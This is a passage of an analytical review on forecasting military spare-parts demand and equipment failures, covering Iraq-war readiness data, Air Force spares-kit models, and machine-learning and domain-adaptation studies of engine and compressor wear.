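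Readiness reports could also overstate how many vehicles worked. In July 2003, battalion reports put about 84 percent of the 4th Infantry Division's Bradleys in working order. A report the division prepared the following year put the figure at 32 percent for the same period and attributed it to shortages of track shoes and other suspension parts. A model that used the battalion reports as its record of breakdowns would have missed most of the Bradleys that were out of service.

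Mechanics found some damage only after they took the vehicles apart. In 2005, the Army projected that 15 percent of the tanks and Bradleys returning from Iraq would need repair at a depot, a central workshop for heavy overhauls. Depot workers then found sand in tank components that soldiers in the units could not normally reach. In 2006, the Army decided to send every returning tank and Bradley to a depot. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the extra cost at no less than $800,000 per tank and $500,000 per Bradley.

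The 15 percent forecast was badly wrong, but the figure that replaced it reflects both new damage and a new rule that sends every vehicle to a depot automatically. Under that rule, the records no longer show how many vehicles would have failed without the work. The Army had learned from Desert Storm to expect sand and introduced special inspections at the start of the Iraq war, but these missed some contaminated parts. Hidden sand may be one reason Chappell and colleagues saw so little deterioration in their data. However, they also found that the share of vehicles fit for missions fell from 2003 to 2004 and largely recovered by 2005, which is hard to reconcile with rapid, lasting damage.

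Armor also caused wear that mileage did not reflect. Bolt-on plates added as much as a ton to a Humvee and more to larger trucks, straining suspensions and transmissions. Among trucks returning from Iraq, 12 percent were beyond economical repair, compared with 4 to 8 percent in the past. A model with vehicle weight among its inputs might have predicted some of the added wear, but only if its training data included trucks that heavy.

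### Helicopter blades and aircraft spares kits

Sand and unpaved airfields wore down the rotor blades of Marine Corps helicopters, but GAO found no shortage of blades. The Marines took 16 blades for their UH-1N helicopters and ordered another 22 over the next year and a half. For the larger CH-53E, they took 33 of a forecast 64 and ordered 55 more. The supply system filled the back orders within two months.

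Navy and Marine Corps officials credited their forecasting system, which combined four years of demand with engineering data and environmental factors. The record does not show that its forecasts were accurate, since later orders exceeded the number of blades the Marines had brought. Units elsewhere sent blades from their own stocks, and crews extended blade life by covering the leading edges with titanium paint and tape. Paved landing areas later reduced erosion.

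Differences in tempo and funding could explain much of the gap in shortages between aircraft and tanks, so the gap alone doesn't show that aircraft are easier to forecast. Army helicopters flew two to three times their peacetime hours, a smaller increase than for tanks and Bradleys. The Army also gave its aviation command priority for extra spares money over the command that bought track shoes and tires.

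*The Operational Impact of Mobility Readiness Spares Package Configuration* (Smith, 2004) examined the spares kits of three Air Force units in the Iraq war and found that they varied in effectiveness. The kits were for the E-3B radar aircraft, the F-16C fighter and the HC-130P rescue aircraft. A kit can fall short even if every forecast failure rate is correct. According to a Pentagon report on the 1999 Kosovo war that Smith quotes, the kits relied on crews taking some parts from other aircraft in the squadron, but often only part of a squadron deployed. Fewer aircraft were also lost than planned, which left more of them needing spares and fewer to strip for parts.

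### Heavy use and wrong forecasts in other wars

Both sides have used artillery heavily in Ukraine, and it shows why a high replacement rate alone does not prove a forecast wrong. Each shot sends hot, high-pressure gas through a howitzer's barrel and erodes the inside. Larger propellant charges erode it more, so armies often measure barrel life in equivalent full charges instead of rounds.

Suppose planners expect a barrel to last 2,000 full charges, which is 100 days at 20 charges a day or 10 days at 200. An army firing at the higher rate needs ten times as many barrels, but the forecast of 2,000 charges is still correct. If rapid fire keeps the metal so hot that the barrel wears out after 1,200 charges, the forecast is wrong, and the army needs almost 17 times as many barrels as it would at 20 charges a day.

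To tell whether a maintenance forecast was wrong for aircraft in the war with Iran, an analyst would need the forecast made before the war, the hours and sorties flown, and a record of the parts that crews removed, showing which had actually failed. A high sortie rate or a shortage of parts would not show that the forecast was wrong.

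## Machine learning tried on military maintenance records

In the RAND study *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques (2024) used past records of the A-10C attack aircraft to compare the part-failure forecasts behind Air Force spares kits with the failures that followed. They also built several machine learning models, which fit the forecasting rule to past examples, and tested whether they predicted failures better.

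### How the Air Force fills a spares kit

The Air Force uses the Aircraft Sustainability Model, software that the Logistics Management Institute (LMI) created in the 1970s, to choose the contents of a kit. Aerospace & Defense Technology's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Predictive Maintenance* (2024) describes the model's four steps: predict failures, calculate shortages, work out how many aircraft the shortages would ground, and rank the parts to buy.

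For the first step, the software uses the Poisson distribution:

*probability of k failures in 30 days = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!*

Here *m* is the average number of failures expected in 30 days, and *k!* is 1 × 2 × … × *k*. Planners need only *m* for each part. Suppose a squadron of 12 aircraft expects an average of two pump failures. The formula gives a 14 percent chance of no failures, 27 percent each for one and two, 18 percent for three, and 14 percent for four or more.

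The second step compares those chances with the stock. With two pumps in the kit, the squadron runs short only if three or more fail, and the average shortage is 0.54 pumps. The third step counts each missing part as one grounded aircraft. The fourth step ranks purchases by how much availability each adds per dollar. In this invented example, a pump costs $50,000, and a valve that fails 0.5 times on average costs $10,000.

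| Order of purchase | Part | Average shortage avoided | Avoided per $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First valve | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 2 | First pump | 0.86 | 0.17 |
| 3 | Second pump | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| 4 | Second valve | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 5 | Third pump | 0.32 | 0.06 |

With no kit, about 80 percent of the aircraft would be flyable after 30 days if crews did not swap parts between them. The first three purchases would raise that to about 95 percent for $110,000.

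The spare stock covers chance variation around the average demand, but it protects much less if the estimate of that average is wrong. With three pumps in the kit, the average shortage is 0.22 pumps. If a war doubles the failure rate, the average shortage rises to 1.35 pumps, about six times as large.

### Results for the A-10C

Zhang and colleagues found that the Air Force's method predicted the failures of many parts poorly. Machine learning predicted them better, and the resulting kits were much more cost-effective. RAND's summary of the study gives no figures for these gains and limits them to a "case-by-case basis," so the models did not help equally with every part.

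The study also found that the existing method, when updated with data, came quite close to matching machine learning. This suggests that much of the improvement came from the records rather than the more complex model. Suppose the planning figure for a pump is four failures in 30 days, but the records show an average of two. Training a neural network on those records would correct the error, but so would replacing the four with a two. The replacement takes less work, is easier to check, and fits directly into the shortage calculation, which needs the chance of each number of failures as well as the average.

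Both options depend on getting the records out of the Air Force's databases. Zhang and colleagues had to extract them by hand through scripts, drop-down lists and nested menus, then clean them extensively. They consider AI practical only as a proof of concept until the Air Force automates the data supply. Once it does, they recommend extending the models to other aircraft one part at a time.

They would keep machine learning out of the later steps, such as deciding which depot should send parts to which base. Splitting the failures among bases leaves too few examples for each base. If a part fails 24 times a year across eight bases, each base averages one failure every four months.

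None of this makes up for the scarcity of wartime data. Zhang and colleagues consider it unclear whether kits based on peacetime records will be adequate in war. Their models could not estimate very rare failures, which may be more common in combat. For parts that fail this rarely, the researchers suggest deliberately overpredicting failures.

### Retraining during a war

Zhang and colleagues also write that regularly retraining a model as new records arrive can keep it adaptable in wartime. Retraining cannot change a kit that a unit has already packed, so any benefit would have to come through resupply. Retraining also needs usable records from the front, and the Air Force lost many of those in 1991.

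Even complete records would contain few failures of most parts. A squadron that averages two pump failures every 30 days will see four or more in about one month out of seven by chance. Four failures in the first month of a war are therefore weak evidence that the rate has doubled. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for the true monthly average, given four failures, runs from about 1 to about 10.

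The analyst must also decide how much weight to give the old records. Two years of peacetime records at two failures a month contain 48 failures. Adding a wartime month with four failures raises the monthly average only to 2.08. Using only the wartime month gives an average of four, but that estimate depends on just four failures. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues, 2024), a companion volume on cybersecurity, describes a similar problem in which a model that needs recent data has less data available.

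Combining data from several units makes a change in the failure rate easier to detect. Ten squadrons flying similar missions should have a total of about 20 pump failures a month in peacetime, and 40 would be very unlikely by chance under the Poisson formula. Real removals often vary more than the formula allows. If their variance were four times the average, 40 would still be unusual but would be much weaker evidence of a change. Retraining could plausibly correct forecasts for common parts within a month or two, provided the units report promptly, but it would do little for a part that fails a few times a year across the whole fleet.

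A short war may also end before retraining has much effect. The 1991 air war lasted about six weeks, so a model retrained on its first 30 days of data would have been useful for less than two weeks. A longer war would leave more time, but the missions could change again after each retraining.

### Orders for parts of a fighter's generator unit

LMI got a less encouraging result in a trial for the Defense Logistics Agency, which manages more than 2 million kinds of spare part. *Forecasting Parts Demand Using Service Data and Machine Learning* (Posadas, Kruger and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt to forecast orders for parts of the generator converter unit, which supplies electrical power on the Navy's F/A-18E/F fighter. The Navy had ranked the unit among the worst causes of lost availability in that fleet, and attributed part of the problem to mechanics who removed it by mistake while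 looking for wiring faults. Some of the recorded demand therefore did not come from failures of the unit.

The records covered 1,419 kinds of part from 2009 to 2018, and most had orders on fewer than two days in that decade. LMI removed the rarest parts and those the agency did not forecast, which left 330. Of these, 271 averaged 26 orders each over the ten years, or about one every five months. For the main comparison, LMI used 11 parts, each with orders on at least 10 percent of days.

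The models had to forecast eight months ahead to allow for the time the agency needs to obtain parts. LMI tried seven machine learning methods and five time-series methods, which forecast a quantity from its past values. Machine learning was best for only two or three of the 11 parts, depending on which of the study's tables one uses. For the rest, a simpler method such as a moving average did better. Nearly all the forecasts from both kinds of method were too low.

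The error measures could make a useless forecast look good. For one rarely ordered part, exponential smoothing, an average that gives recent data more weight, predicted zero orders in every month. It had the smallest average error of the five time-series methods, but a planner who followed it would have stocked nothing. In a separate test, LMI's models predicted only whether a part would have any orders on a given day eight months later. When the best model predicted an order, it was right 44 percent of the time, and it missed 83 percent of the days with orders.

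The sparse data that Posadas and colleagues blame cannot fully explain the low forecasts, because forecasts were also too low for the most frequently ordered part, which had orders in almost every week of the test. Orders rose over the decade, so forecasts made eight months ahead may also have lagged behind demand, as the Army's 24-month average did in 2003.

LMI had assumed that demand was stable after running a standard check, the augmented Dickey–Fuller test, but appears to have misread the result. As the study describes the test, the high p-values mean that it failed to rule out a drifting average, but LMI took them as proof of stability.

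Machine learning did better when LMI forecast the total number of maintenance jobs on the unit, roughly 1,200 a month. The best model was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. Its monthly forecasts were off by 137 jobs on average, compared with 200 for the moving average. More complex models were not more accurate. A recurrent neural network, which is designed for sequences, was off by 201.

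The good result depended on which years the models trained on. LMI identified three dates when the rate of maintenance work changed, and deliberately included the middle one, April 2015, in the training data. When it left that change out, every model did much worse. This is the trial's most direct evidence about distribution shift, and it came from ordinary changes in a peacetime decade. LMI also chose some settings by how well the models performed in the test period, so all the methods look more accurate than they would be in service.

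The trial could not show how demand responds to tempo, because the models used only the month of the year and either past orders or past maintenance jobs, not flying hours or sorties. To turn a forecast of jobs into a forecast of parts, LMI would also have to assume that a typical job always uses the same mix of parts. That assumption did not hold in 1991, when maintainers reseated components instead of replacing them.

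Posadas and colleagues conclude that their models did not improve on the agency's own forecasts, but they never compared the two directly. The agency forecasts orders from depots, while LMI's data came from the units that fly the aircraft.

### Fault codes on Army vehicles

Sensors avoid the problem of sparse orders because they produce readings every second. In *Generative Learning for Simulation of Vehicle Faults*, Kuiper, Lin and colleagues (2024) used several months of sensor data from US Army vehicles in the field. Their model predicts whether a vehicle's computer will record a fault code in the next 30 minutes and, if so, when. Fault codes are automatic warnings, not breakdowns, and the data contained no record of actual failures, so Kuiper and colleagues relied on earlier work that linked the codes to failures.

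For each vehicle, one of the model's networks uses 36 hours of data to find how fault codes relate to 38 sensor signals. Another uses the latest three hours to project those signals 30 minutes ahead. The first network then turns the projected signals into a projected pattern of faults, and a random forest converts that pattern into a yes-or-no prediction.

This version scored 0.950 on area under the curve, the probability that the model rates a random period with a fault as riskier than a random period without one. Guessing scores 0.5, and two simpler networks scored 0.52 and 0.46.

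A model that scores 0.950 can still raise many false alarms, because most periods contain no fault. If 100 of 1,000 half-hour periods contain a fault, the model might detect the fault in 85 of them and also raise an alarm in 90 of the other 900, so more than half of its alarms would be false.

A second version scored 0.978 because it also had a description of the vehicle's operating state. In the test, that description came from sensor readings taken during the 30 minutes the model was forecasting, which nobody would have in service. Kuiper and colleagues argue that maintainers could choose the right state from what they know about a vehicle, such as its mileage and engine hours. That may work, but the 0.978 score does not show how well the model would perform with states chosen this way.

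The computer sorted the vehicles' sensor histories into five operating states, which differed in location, mileage, engine hours and vehicle version. These states matter for high tempo because they let a user estimate how often faults would occur under other conditions. The simulated chance of a fault in half an hour ranged from 6.9 to 11.1 percent.

These figures may not predict what happens when one vehicle moves to another location. Kuiper and colleagues note that locations often have different maintenance programs, so the effect of location can't be separated from the effect of maintenance. They checked the simulated rates against published Army readiness rates of 80 to 100 percent. But readiness rates measure the share of vehicles fit for duty, not the chance of a fault code in the next half hour, so the agreement does little to validate the simulation.

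Kuiper and colleagues randomly split data from the same vehicles into training and test sets. They justify this by arguing that a working system would keep updating as each vehicle runs. That is reasonable for a truck on its usual routes, but the test does not cover a truck that has just arrived in a war zone. A 30-minute warning is too short to order a part, though it might let a driver stop before the damage gets worse. They hope to extend the forecast to hours.

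### What tests on past records can show

A test on past records costs little and puts no aircraft at risk. It can show that a planning figure is wrong, as it did for many A-10C parts, and it can keep a force from buying a complex model that does no better than a moving average.

A test against past records cannot show what would have happened if crews had acted on the forecasts. A crew that replaces a pump early changes every later record of that pump, and may damage something else during the work. The test also scores forecasts against the records even where the records are wrong. A model that predicts mistaken removals of a generator unit will score well, although better fault-finding would cost less than more spares.

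The choice of test records also limits the conclusion. LMI tested on the latest part of its data, which is a harder test than a random split because conditions can change over time. For a fleet that has deployed, analysts could go further by fitting a model to flights from the home base and testing it on flights from the deployment. The result would describe only that deployment and would depend on how well the deployed unit kept its records.

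### Systems in service

The largest gains reported for a working system come from the company that sells it. C3 AI's *AI for Fleet Readiness Across the U.S. Department of Defense* reports a 40 percent reduction in unscheduled maintenance on monitored systems and a 6 percent improvement in mission capability, which measures how often aircraft are fit to fly at least one of their missions. The work began through the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. C3 AI and the Air Force combined 7 to 10 years of data from 10 to 12 sources, and C3 AI then trained 30 models to estimate how likely high-priority subsystems were to fail. C3 AI says the Air Force's system, known as PANDA, covers 3,110 aircraft of 16 types.

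Unscheduled maintenance can fall even if the forecasts are inaccurate. Suppose crews used to make 100 unscheduled repairs a year on a subsystem. They begin replacing parts based on the model's forecasts, and unscheduled repairs fall to 60, but they now also make 80 scheduled replacements. Unscheduled maintenance has fallen by 40 percent, while total work has risen by 40 percent and the fleet uses more parts. That may be worthwhile in peacetime, when an unexpected failure costs more than an early replacement, but it could be a mistake in a war with few spares. To judge the claim, an outsider would need the number of scheduled replacements, the condition of the parts that crews removed, and a comparison group of aircraft without the system.

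The services had little such evidence when GAO audited them in 2022. Army and Navy officials gave examples in which predictive maintenance may have prevented accidents on Apache helicopters and F/A-18 fighters, but individual successes do not show how many failures the systems missed or how many alarms were false. One airline told GAO that more than 95 percent of its predictive alerts were valid. Airlines fly regular schedules, however, so their use of aircraft changes less than a fighter squadron's would in war.

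GAO also found that the services had begun letting units order parts before the old ones broke. This makes forecasts more useful, but an order no longer always means that a part has broken. For a model trained on orders from earlier years, demand would appear to rise even if parts were failing no more often.

Fleet-wide readiness has not visibly improved. Luckenbaugh writes that Diana Maurer, a GAO director, reported in May 2026 that mission-capable rates had declined as the services struggled with maintenance delays, parts shortages and too few trained personnel. Better forecasts cannot fix all of these problems, so the decline does not prove that predictive maintenance has failed. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Challenges to Aircraft Readiness*, the head of Air Combat Command gives spare parts, including deployed kits, first priority for any new money.

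Air Force officials quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment* said in summer 2026 that most of their AI efforts in maintenance and supply were still experiments or market research. Software that uses past data already helps maintain engines for the T-38 trainer and the C-130 transport, and the Air Force will soon extend it to the F100 fighter engine. The Air Force is also testing a tool that identifies the F-16 parts most likely to ground the aircraft, and plans to add AI-based maintenance to the B-52 bomber within a year.

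Several of these projects draw on decades of records from old aircraft. Having so many years of data helps because failures are rare, but the officials were worried about its quality. Brigadier General William Ottati, who oversees mobility aircraft programs, said that "if you're using bad data, you're going to get bad answers," and he wants vendors to explain where their data come from.

### Accuracy at normal and high tempo

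Neither the reported results of these trials nor the accounts of systems in service compare a model's accuracy at normal and high tempo. The closest evidence, from the RAND study by Mills and colleagues and Sherbrooke's figures for Desert Storm, concerns simpler formulas rather than machine learning.

A useful comparison would test one model on the same parts in peacetime and wartime, without retraining it in between. The model would need the hours and sorties that crews actually flew, because errors in the flying plan could otherwise be mistaken for errors in the model. The comparison would also need a simple formula as a benchmark. If the errors of both the model and the formula doubled in wartime, the cause would probably be the change in conditions or record-keeping, and replacing the model with the formula would not help.

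## Experiments that train under one set of conditions and test under another

In a simulation or a laboratory, researchers can compare a model's accuracy in normal and changed conditions, because they choose the conditions and know when each unit fails. They train the model on data from units under one set of conditions and test it on units under another. Ideally, they also train a similar model on data from the second set of conditions. Without that benchmark, a high error might only mean that failures under the new conditions are hard for any model to predict.

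Suppose a model is off by 50 flights in the new conditions, while a model trained there is off by 15. The shift has cost 35 flights of accuracy. If a training method that uses some data from the new conditions cuts the error to 29, it has recovered 21 of the 35, or 60 percent:

*share of loss recovered = (error without adaptation − error with adaptation) ÷ (error without adaptation − error when trained on the new conditions)*

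### NASA's simulated engines

Many of these experiments use data from C-MAPSS, a NASA simulation of a turbofan engine. Ürgen and Altınel tested their network on data from the same simulation. Each record follows one engine over time, with 21 sensor readings and three settings (altitude, speed and throttle). Every engine starts with a little wear, but the amount varies. The simulation then damages the high-pressure compressor, and in two of the four data sets also the fan, until the engine fails.

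| Data set | Training engines | Flight regimes | Kinds of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| FD002 | 260 | 6 | 1 |
| FD003 | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| FD004 | 249 | 6 | 2 |

The single regime is at sea level, while the six regimes combine altitudes up to 42,000 feet with different speeds and throttle settings. Test records stop before failure, and researchers compare the forecast number of flights left at that point with the true number. They report the root-mean-square error and often NASA's score, which penalizes predicting failure too late more heavily than predicting it too early.

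A newer data set, N-CMAPSS, simulates whole flights, including climb and descent, from conditions recorded aboard real airliners. Nejjar, Geissmann and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Adaptation via Alignment of Operation Profile for Remaining Useful Lifetime Prediction*, explain that each engine's health declines steadily until a fault begins, then exponentially until the end of the engine's life. The simulation also links wear to how each engine has flown. Some engines fly only short routes of one to three hours, some fly medium routes, and some fly routes of more than five hours.

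### How domain adaptation works

Domain adaptation uses data from the new conditions during training, often without any record of when those units failed. Da Costa, Akçay and colleagues (2019), in *Remaining Useful Lifetime Prediction via Deep Domain Adaptation*, built an early version for forecasts of remaining life. Their network has three parts:

- A feature extractor turns a window of sensor readings, here 30 flights long, into a list of numbers known as features.
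- A predictor turns the features into a forecast of remaining life.
- A domain classifier uses the same features to estimate whether the window came from the old conditions or the new ones.

In each round of training, the computer takes a batch of windows from both sets of conditions. It measures the forecast error on the old windows only, because only those have known answers, and it measures the classifier's error on all of them. It then adjusts the predictor to reduce the forecast error and the classifier to reduce the classification error. It adjusts the extractor to reduce the forecast error but *increase* the classification error. In other words, the extractor's settings minimize

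*forecast error on old windows − α × classification error on all windows*

where α sets how much weight the second goal gets. If training succeeds, the classifier does little better than chance, so the features contain few signs of which conditions a window came from. The predictor has trained only on old windows, but new windows now produce similar inputs.

Exhaust temperature, for example, depends on both power and wear. If the new flights use more power, the raw temperature distinguishes them from the old ones. An extractor that outputs the difference between the temperature and its normal value at that power would remove this distinction but keep the effect of wear.

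Some methods replace the classifier with a formula for the distance between the two sets of features. One formula compares their averages, and another compares how the features vary together. In their survey, *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, Wang, Ragab and colleagues (2025) consider these methods easier to train but less able to handle complicated shifts.

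All of these methods are meant to reduce the shift penalty in Le and Nguyen's error bound, but they cannot ensure that a single model fits both sets of conditions.

### How much accuracy adaptation recovered

Da Costa and colleagues tested all 12 possible transfers among the four C-MAPSS data sets. The errors below are measured in flights and averaged over ten runs.

| Transfer | What changes | No adaptation | With adaptation | Trained on new conditions |
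|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 to FD002 | One regime to six | 71.7 | 48.6 | 17.8 |
| FD003 to FD004 | One regime to six | 69.3 | 47.9 | 21.3 |
| FD002 to FD001 | Six regimes to one | 164.8 | 28.1 | 13.6 |
| FD004 to FD003 | Six regimes to one | 157.3 | 27.8 | 12.5 |
| FD001 to FD003 | One more kind of fault | 51.2 | 45.9 | 12.5 |
| FD004 to FD002 | One fewer kind of fault | 20.9 | 24.9 | 17.8 |

Adaptation recovered about 90 percent of the loss when the model was trained on six regimes and tested on one, but only about 44 percent when it was trained on one and tested on six. Going from one regime to several is closer to what happens in a war, and even the 44 percent overstates the benefit. On FD002, the adapted model's forecasts all stayed close to the average remaining life. That lowers the typical error, but a maintainer can't decide which engine to remove from a forecast that barely changes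 as an engine wears out.

The 90 percent figure also needs correcting, because the errors without adaptation were unusually large. The model trained on FD004 was off by 188 flights on FD001, although the training labels never went above 125. Da Costa and colleagues had rescaled each data set separately to run from 0 to 1, partly to make the sets differ more. They then tried the standard alternative of subtracting each sensor's average and dividing by its standard deviation within each data set. This cut the error from 188 to 53 flights without adaptation. Adaptation reduced it to 33, compared with 15 for a model trained on FD001. Measured from this fairer baseline, adaptation recovered about half of the loss.

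Wang and colleagues ran eight adaptation methods on the same 12 transfers, using one network design. The average error was 36.4 flights without adaptation and 21.9 with the best method. A method like da Costa's reached 26.7, and one method raised the average error to 41.0. The survey's tables omit models trained on the new conditions, so they do not show how much of the avoidable error each method removed.

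The survey's results also differ from the earlier paper's on which changes increase error the most. For FD001 to FD002, Wang and colleagues report an error of 17.2 flights without adaptation, compared with da Costa's 71.7. Without adaptation, the survey's four transfers that change only the flight regimes have the smallest errors, from 16 to 24 flights, while the eight that change the kinds of fault have errors from 36 to 61. In da Costa's results, changes of regime generally produce the larger errors. The survey used 14 sensors and a different network, and its data preparation may have removed much of the difference between regimes. Another possibility is that its tables swapped FD002 and FD003, since correcting a swap would make its pattern look more like da Costa's. Until someone resolves the difference, neither set of figures is a reliable guide to how much a change of regime increases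 error.

Adaptation can also make predictions less accurate. On one of the survey's six N-CMAPSS transfers, from data set DS01 to DS03, all eight methods increased the error, from 9.4 flights to between 9.9 and 12.2. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two data sets were already similar, or that the methods matched noise as well as useful signals. CADA, the method with the best average on C-MAPSS, cut the error from 19.8 to 7.2 flights on one N-CMAPSS transfer but raised it from 25.9 to 29.1 on another. A user with no failure records from the new conditions could not tell whether adaptation had helped or hurt.

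Whether a method appears to help also depends on the error measure. In the transfer from FD001 to FD002, one method raised the typical error slightly, from 17.2 to 17.9 flights, but cut the average NASA penalty from 22.6 to 7.3. The method had evidently removed some very late forecasts, and for an engine that may justify the small loss of accuracy elsewhere.

### How matching the data can hide wear

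The extractor is supposed to remove signs of the operating conditions, but it can also remove signs of wear when the old and new data contain units at different stages of life.

Suppose every engine lasts 200 flights. The old records cover whole engine lives, while the new ones come from recently overhauled engines that have used at most 40 percent of their lives. Any window with heavy wear must come from the old records, so wear helps the classifier tell the two sets apart. To make their features look alike, the extractor can discard wear or stretch the new engines' range to match that of the old records. If it stretches the range evenly, a new-record engine at 20 percent of its life looks like an old-record engine at 50 percent. The model then predicts 100 remaining flights when the engine has 160.

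The error is more dangerous if the new data come from worn engines. If they have all used between 60 and 100 percent of their lives, an engine at 80 percent is in the middle of the new range and again looks like an engine at 50 percent in the old data. The model forecasts 100 more flights, but the engine has only 40 left.

Wang and colleagues write that in practice, data from the new conditions usually come mostly from healthy engines, with few or none near failure. Some researchers therefore divide each engine's life into stages and match engines from the two sets of conditions stage by stage. Since nobody knows the true stage of the engines in the new conditions, several of these methods sort them using forecasts from the model trained under the original conditions. If that model is badly wrong in the new conditions, it will put engines in the wrong stages, and the matching will reinforce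 the mistake.

A related problem is that long flights contain more cruising than short ones, so matching all the readings at once can pair some cruise readings from long flights with climb readings from short ones. The extractor may then blur differences that matter for wear. Nejjar and colleagues tried to prevent this by aligning the operating profile, the sequence of phases that every flight goes through. They used the change in altitude to sort readings into ascending, steady and descending flight, and gave each phase its own domain classifier so that climb readings are compared only with other climb readings.

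They tested the method on 15 N-CMAPSS engines, five for each flight length. The errors below are on the paper's own scale.

| Transfer | No adaptation | One classifier | One classifier per phase | Trained on new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short to long flights | 7.34 | 4.38 | 3.90 | 2.17 |
| Short to medium flights | 4.59 | 4.07 | 3.71 | 3.16 |
| Medium to long flights | 2.63 | 2.75 | 2.66 | 2.17 |

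When a model trained on short flights was tested on long ones, adaptation with a single classifier recovered 57 percent of the lost accuracy, and adaptation with separate classifiers recovered 67 percent. This partly tests the model beyond its training range, because the long flights reach altitudes and speeds that the short ones do not. A model trained on medium flights lost little accuracy on long ones, and adaptation did not improve it. If real engines behave similarly, a fleet that regularly flies some medium-length sorties in peacetime would need much less correction to its models when sorties get longer.

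Aligning the phases does not solve the problem of unequal wear. If none of the new engines is worn, heavy wear during a climb still identifies an engine as old. The experiment avoided this problem because every engine in both groups ran to failure and the model started forecasting only once a fault had begun. The researchers assumed that the time when the fault began was known. They also chose the methods' settings using the short-to-long transfer and held out no engines for a final test, so the results for that transfer may be somewhat optimistic.

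### Compressors from airline service

Real aircraft can differ from one another much more than simulated ones do. In *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions*, Zhang, Prakash and Tang (2026) studied 18 compressors that supply air to airliner cabins. Collins Aerospace funded the study and supplied the service records, each of which runs from installation to a planned removal.

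The model relies mainly on surge margin, a measure of how far a compressor is from unstable airflow. The margin shrinks as the compressor wears, but it also changes with speed. Within a single flight, it can vary as much as it declines over thousands of hours. The researchers therefore kept only readings from high-speed operation, mostly climb and cruise, and averaged them over many flights. They used these averages to calculate the current margin and its decline since installation, each divided by the hours flown.

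They also gave the model a clock that converts flight hours into a position in the compressor's life. In the basic version, the clock runs at the same rate for every compressor. If the training compressors lasted about 6,600 hours, hour 9,000 is a position outside the training data. In the recalibrated version, the researchers fitted a line to the early decline in surge margin and used it to estimate when the compressor would reach the level at which others had been due for removal. They then set the clock to that life. This requires early readings from the new compressor but no record of its removal.

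The main test used two compressors from one aircraft for training, with lives of about 6,300 and 6,900 hours. The table shows the average error in flight hours.

| Test compressor | Its life | Fixed clock | Recalibrated clock | Recalibrated clock, different model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same aircraft, different position | 9,665 | 1,530 | 1,222 | 1,237 |
| Different aircraft, same position | 6,600 | 128 | 245 | 128 |
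| Different aircraft and position | 11,300 | 1,952 | 1,149 | 761 |

With a fixed clock, the model did very well on another aircraft's compressor that happened to last about as long as the training pair, but badly on the two that lasted longer. For the last compressor, the fixed clock was worse than no clock, which gave an error of 1,730 hours. Recalibration brought the error down to 1,149 hours, and changing to a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, brought it to 761.

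Zhang, Prakash and Tang then held out each of the 18 compressors in turn and trained on the other 17. Recalibration with the Gaussian process reduced the average error from 1,276 hours to 412. It improved the forecasts for 16 compressors and made them worse for two. For four compressors, the error stayed above 850 hours. In three of those four, the early decline in surge margin was unusually hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between flights.

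These errors would probably be larger in service. The model forecasts the fraction of life remaining, and the researchers converted it to hours using the compressor's actual total life, which an operator does not know until the compressor is removed. An operator could estimate the total from the hours already flown, but this magnifies errors early in life. Suppose a compressor that will last 10,000 hours has flown 1,000, and the model estimates that 15 percent of its life is used instead of 10. The study's conversion gives an error of 500 hours. An operator who divides 1,000 by 0.15 would estimate a total life of 6,667 hours, making the forecast of remaining life 3,333 hours too low.

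The airlines also removed the compressors at planned times, so the model learned those times, which may not be when the compressors would have failed. Recalibration also assumes that the early rate of decline continues. If a compressor flew 3,000 hours in mild conditions and then moved to a dusty base, its recalibration would be based on the mild hours.

### A Navy compressor in winter and summer

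A change in temperature alone may be enough to make a model less accurate. Dingley, Eklund and colleagues tested this by running a ship's air compressor in winter and again in summer at a US Navy laboratory in Philadelphia. Navy ships use air compressors to help start engines and launch weapons, and submarines also use them to control buoyancy. The team reported the test in *Impact of Environmental Temperature Variation on Vibration-Based Fault Detection for Air Compressors* at the Prognostics and Health Management Society in 2025.

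The researchers recorded the compressor's vibration in three directions, 10,000 times a second, in eight states, including switched off, running normally, leaking air, and running with a worn piston or with restricted air or cooling water. In each run, the compressor worked normally for 20 to 30 minutes and then with a fault for about 10. They trained a random forest to identify the state from the strength of vibration at different frequencies.

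The model trained on winter data and the one trained on summer data each did poorly in the other season. The frequencies that best revealed faults differed between the seasons. Dingley and colleagues suggest several physical reasons. Cold air is denser and changes the load on the compressor, while heat thins the oil and makes metal parts expand, which alters the gaps in bearings. A third model, trained on both seasons, did much better than either.

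The experiment supports training on varied conditions, but it does not prove that temperature caused all of the drop. The researchers tested one compressor, during one period in each season, so anything else that changed between the two periods, such as wear on the machine, would look like an effect of the season. Testing a winter model on other winter days would help separate these causes. Some of the faults were also weak. The researchers meant to cut the flow of cooling water by 50 percent but cut it by only about 15, and all three models failed to detect the restricted air inlet. The task was to identify a fault that was already present, not to forecast remaining life.

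The combined model was trained on data from both seasons, so its success does not show how well it would work in a climate hotter than a Philadelphia summer.

### Tests with no data from the new conditions

Goodarzi and colleagues assumed that analysts have no data from the new conditions, which is close to a force's position on the first day of a war. They compared four kinds of neural network with 70 combinations of simpler methods, which calculate features such as averages or the strength of certain frequencies and then classify them. They did not use domain adaptation.

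The simpler methods did better on four of the seven tasks when a whole group of records was missing from training. Two tasks came from a hydraulic test rig, where the records were grouped by cooling level (3, 20 or 100 percent). The best model correctly identified the state of a valve 97 percent of the time and that of a pressure accumulator 85 percent of the time. The best and worst models on these tasks were about 60 percentage points apart. Random tests had mostly hidden such differences, so an analyst who relied on them could easily have picked a bad model.

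The best simple model for the valve used only four features, all from the part of the pressure signal where the valve switches. That may explain why a change in cooling hardly affected the model. A model that relied on other parts of the signal could have done equally well in random tests and still depended on the cooling level.

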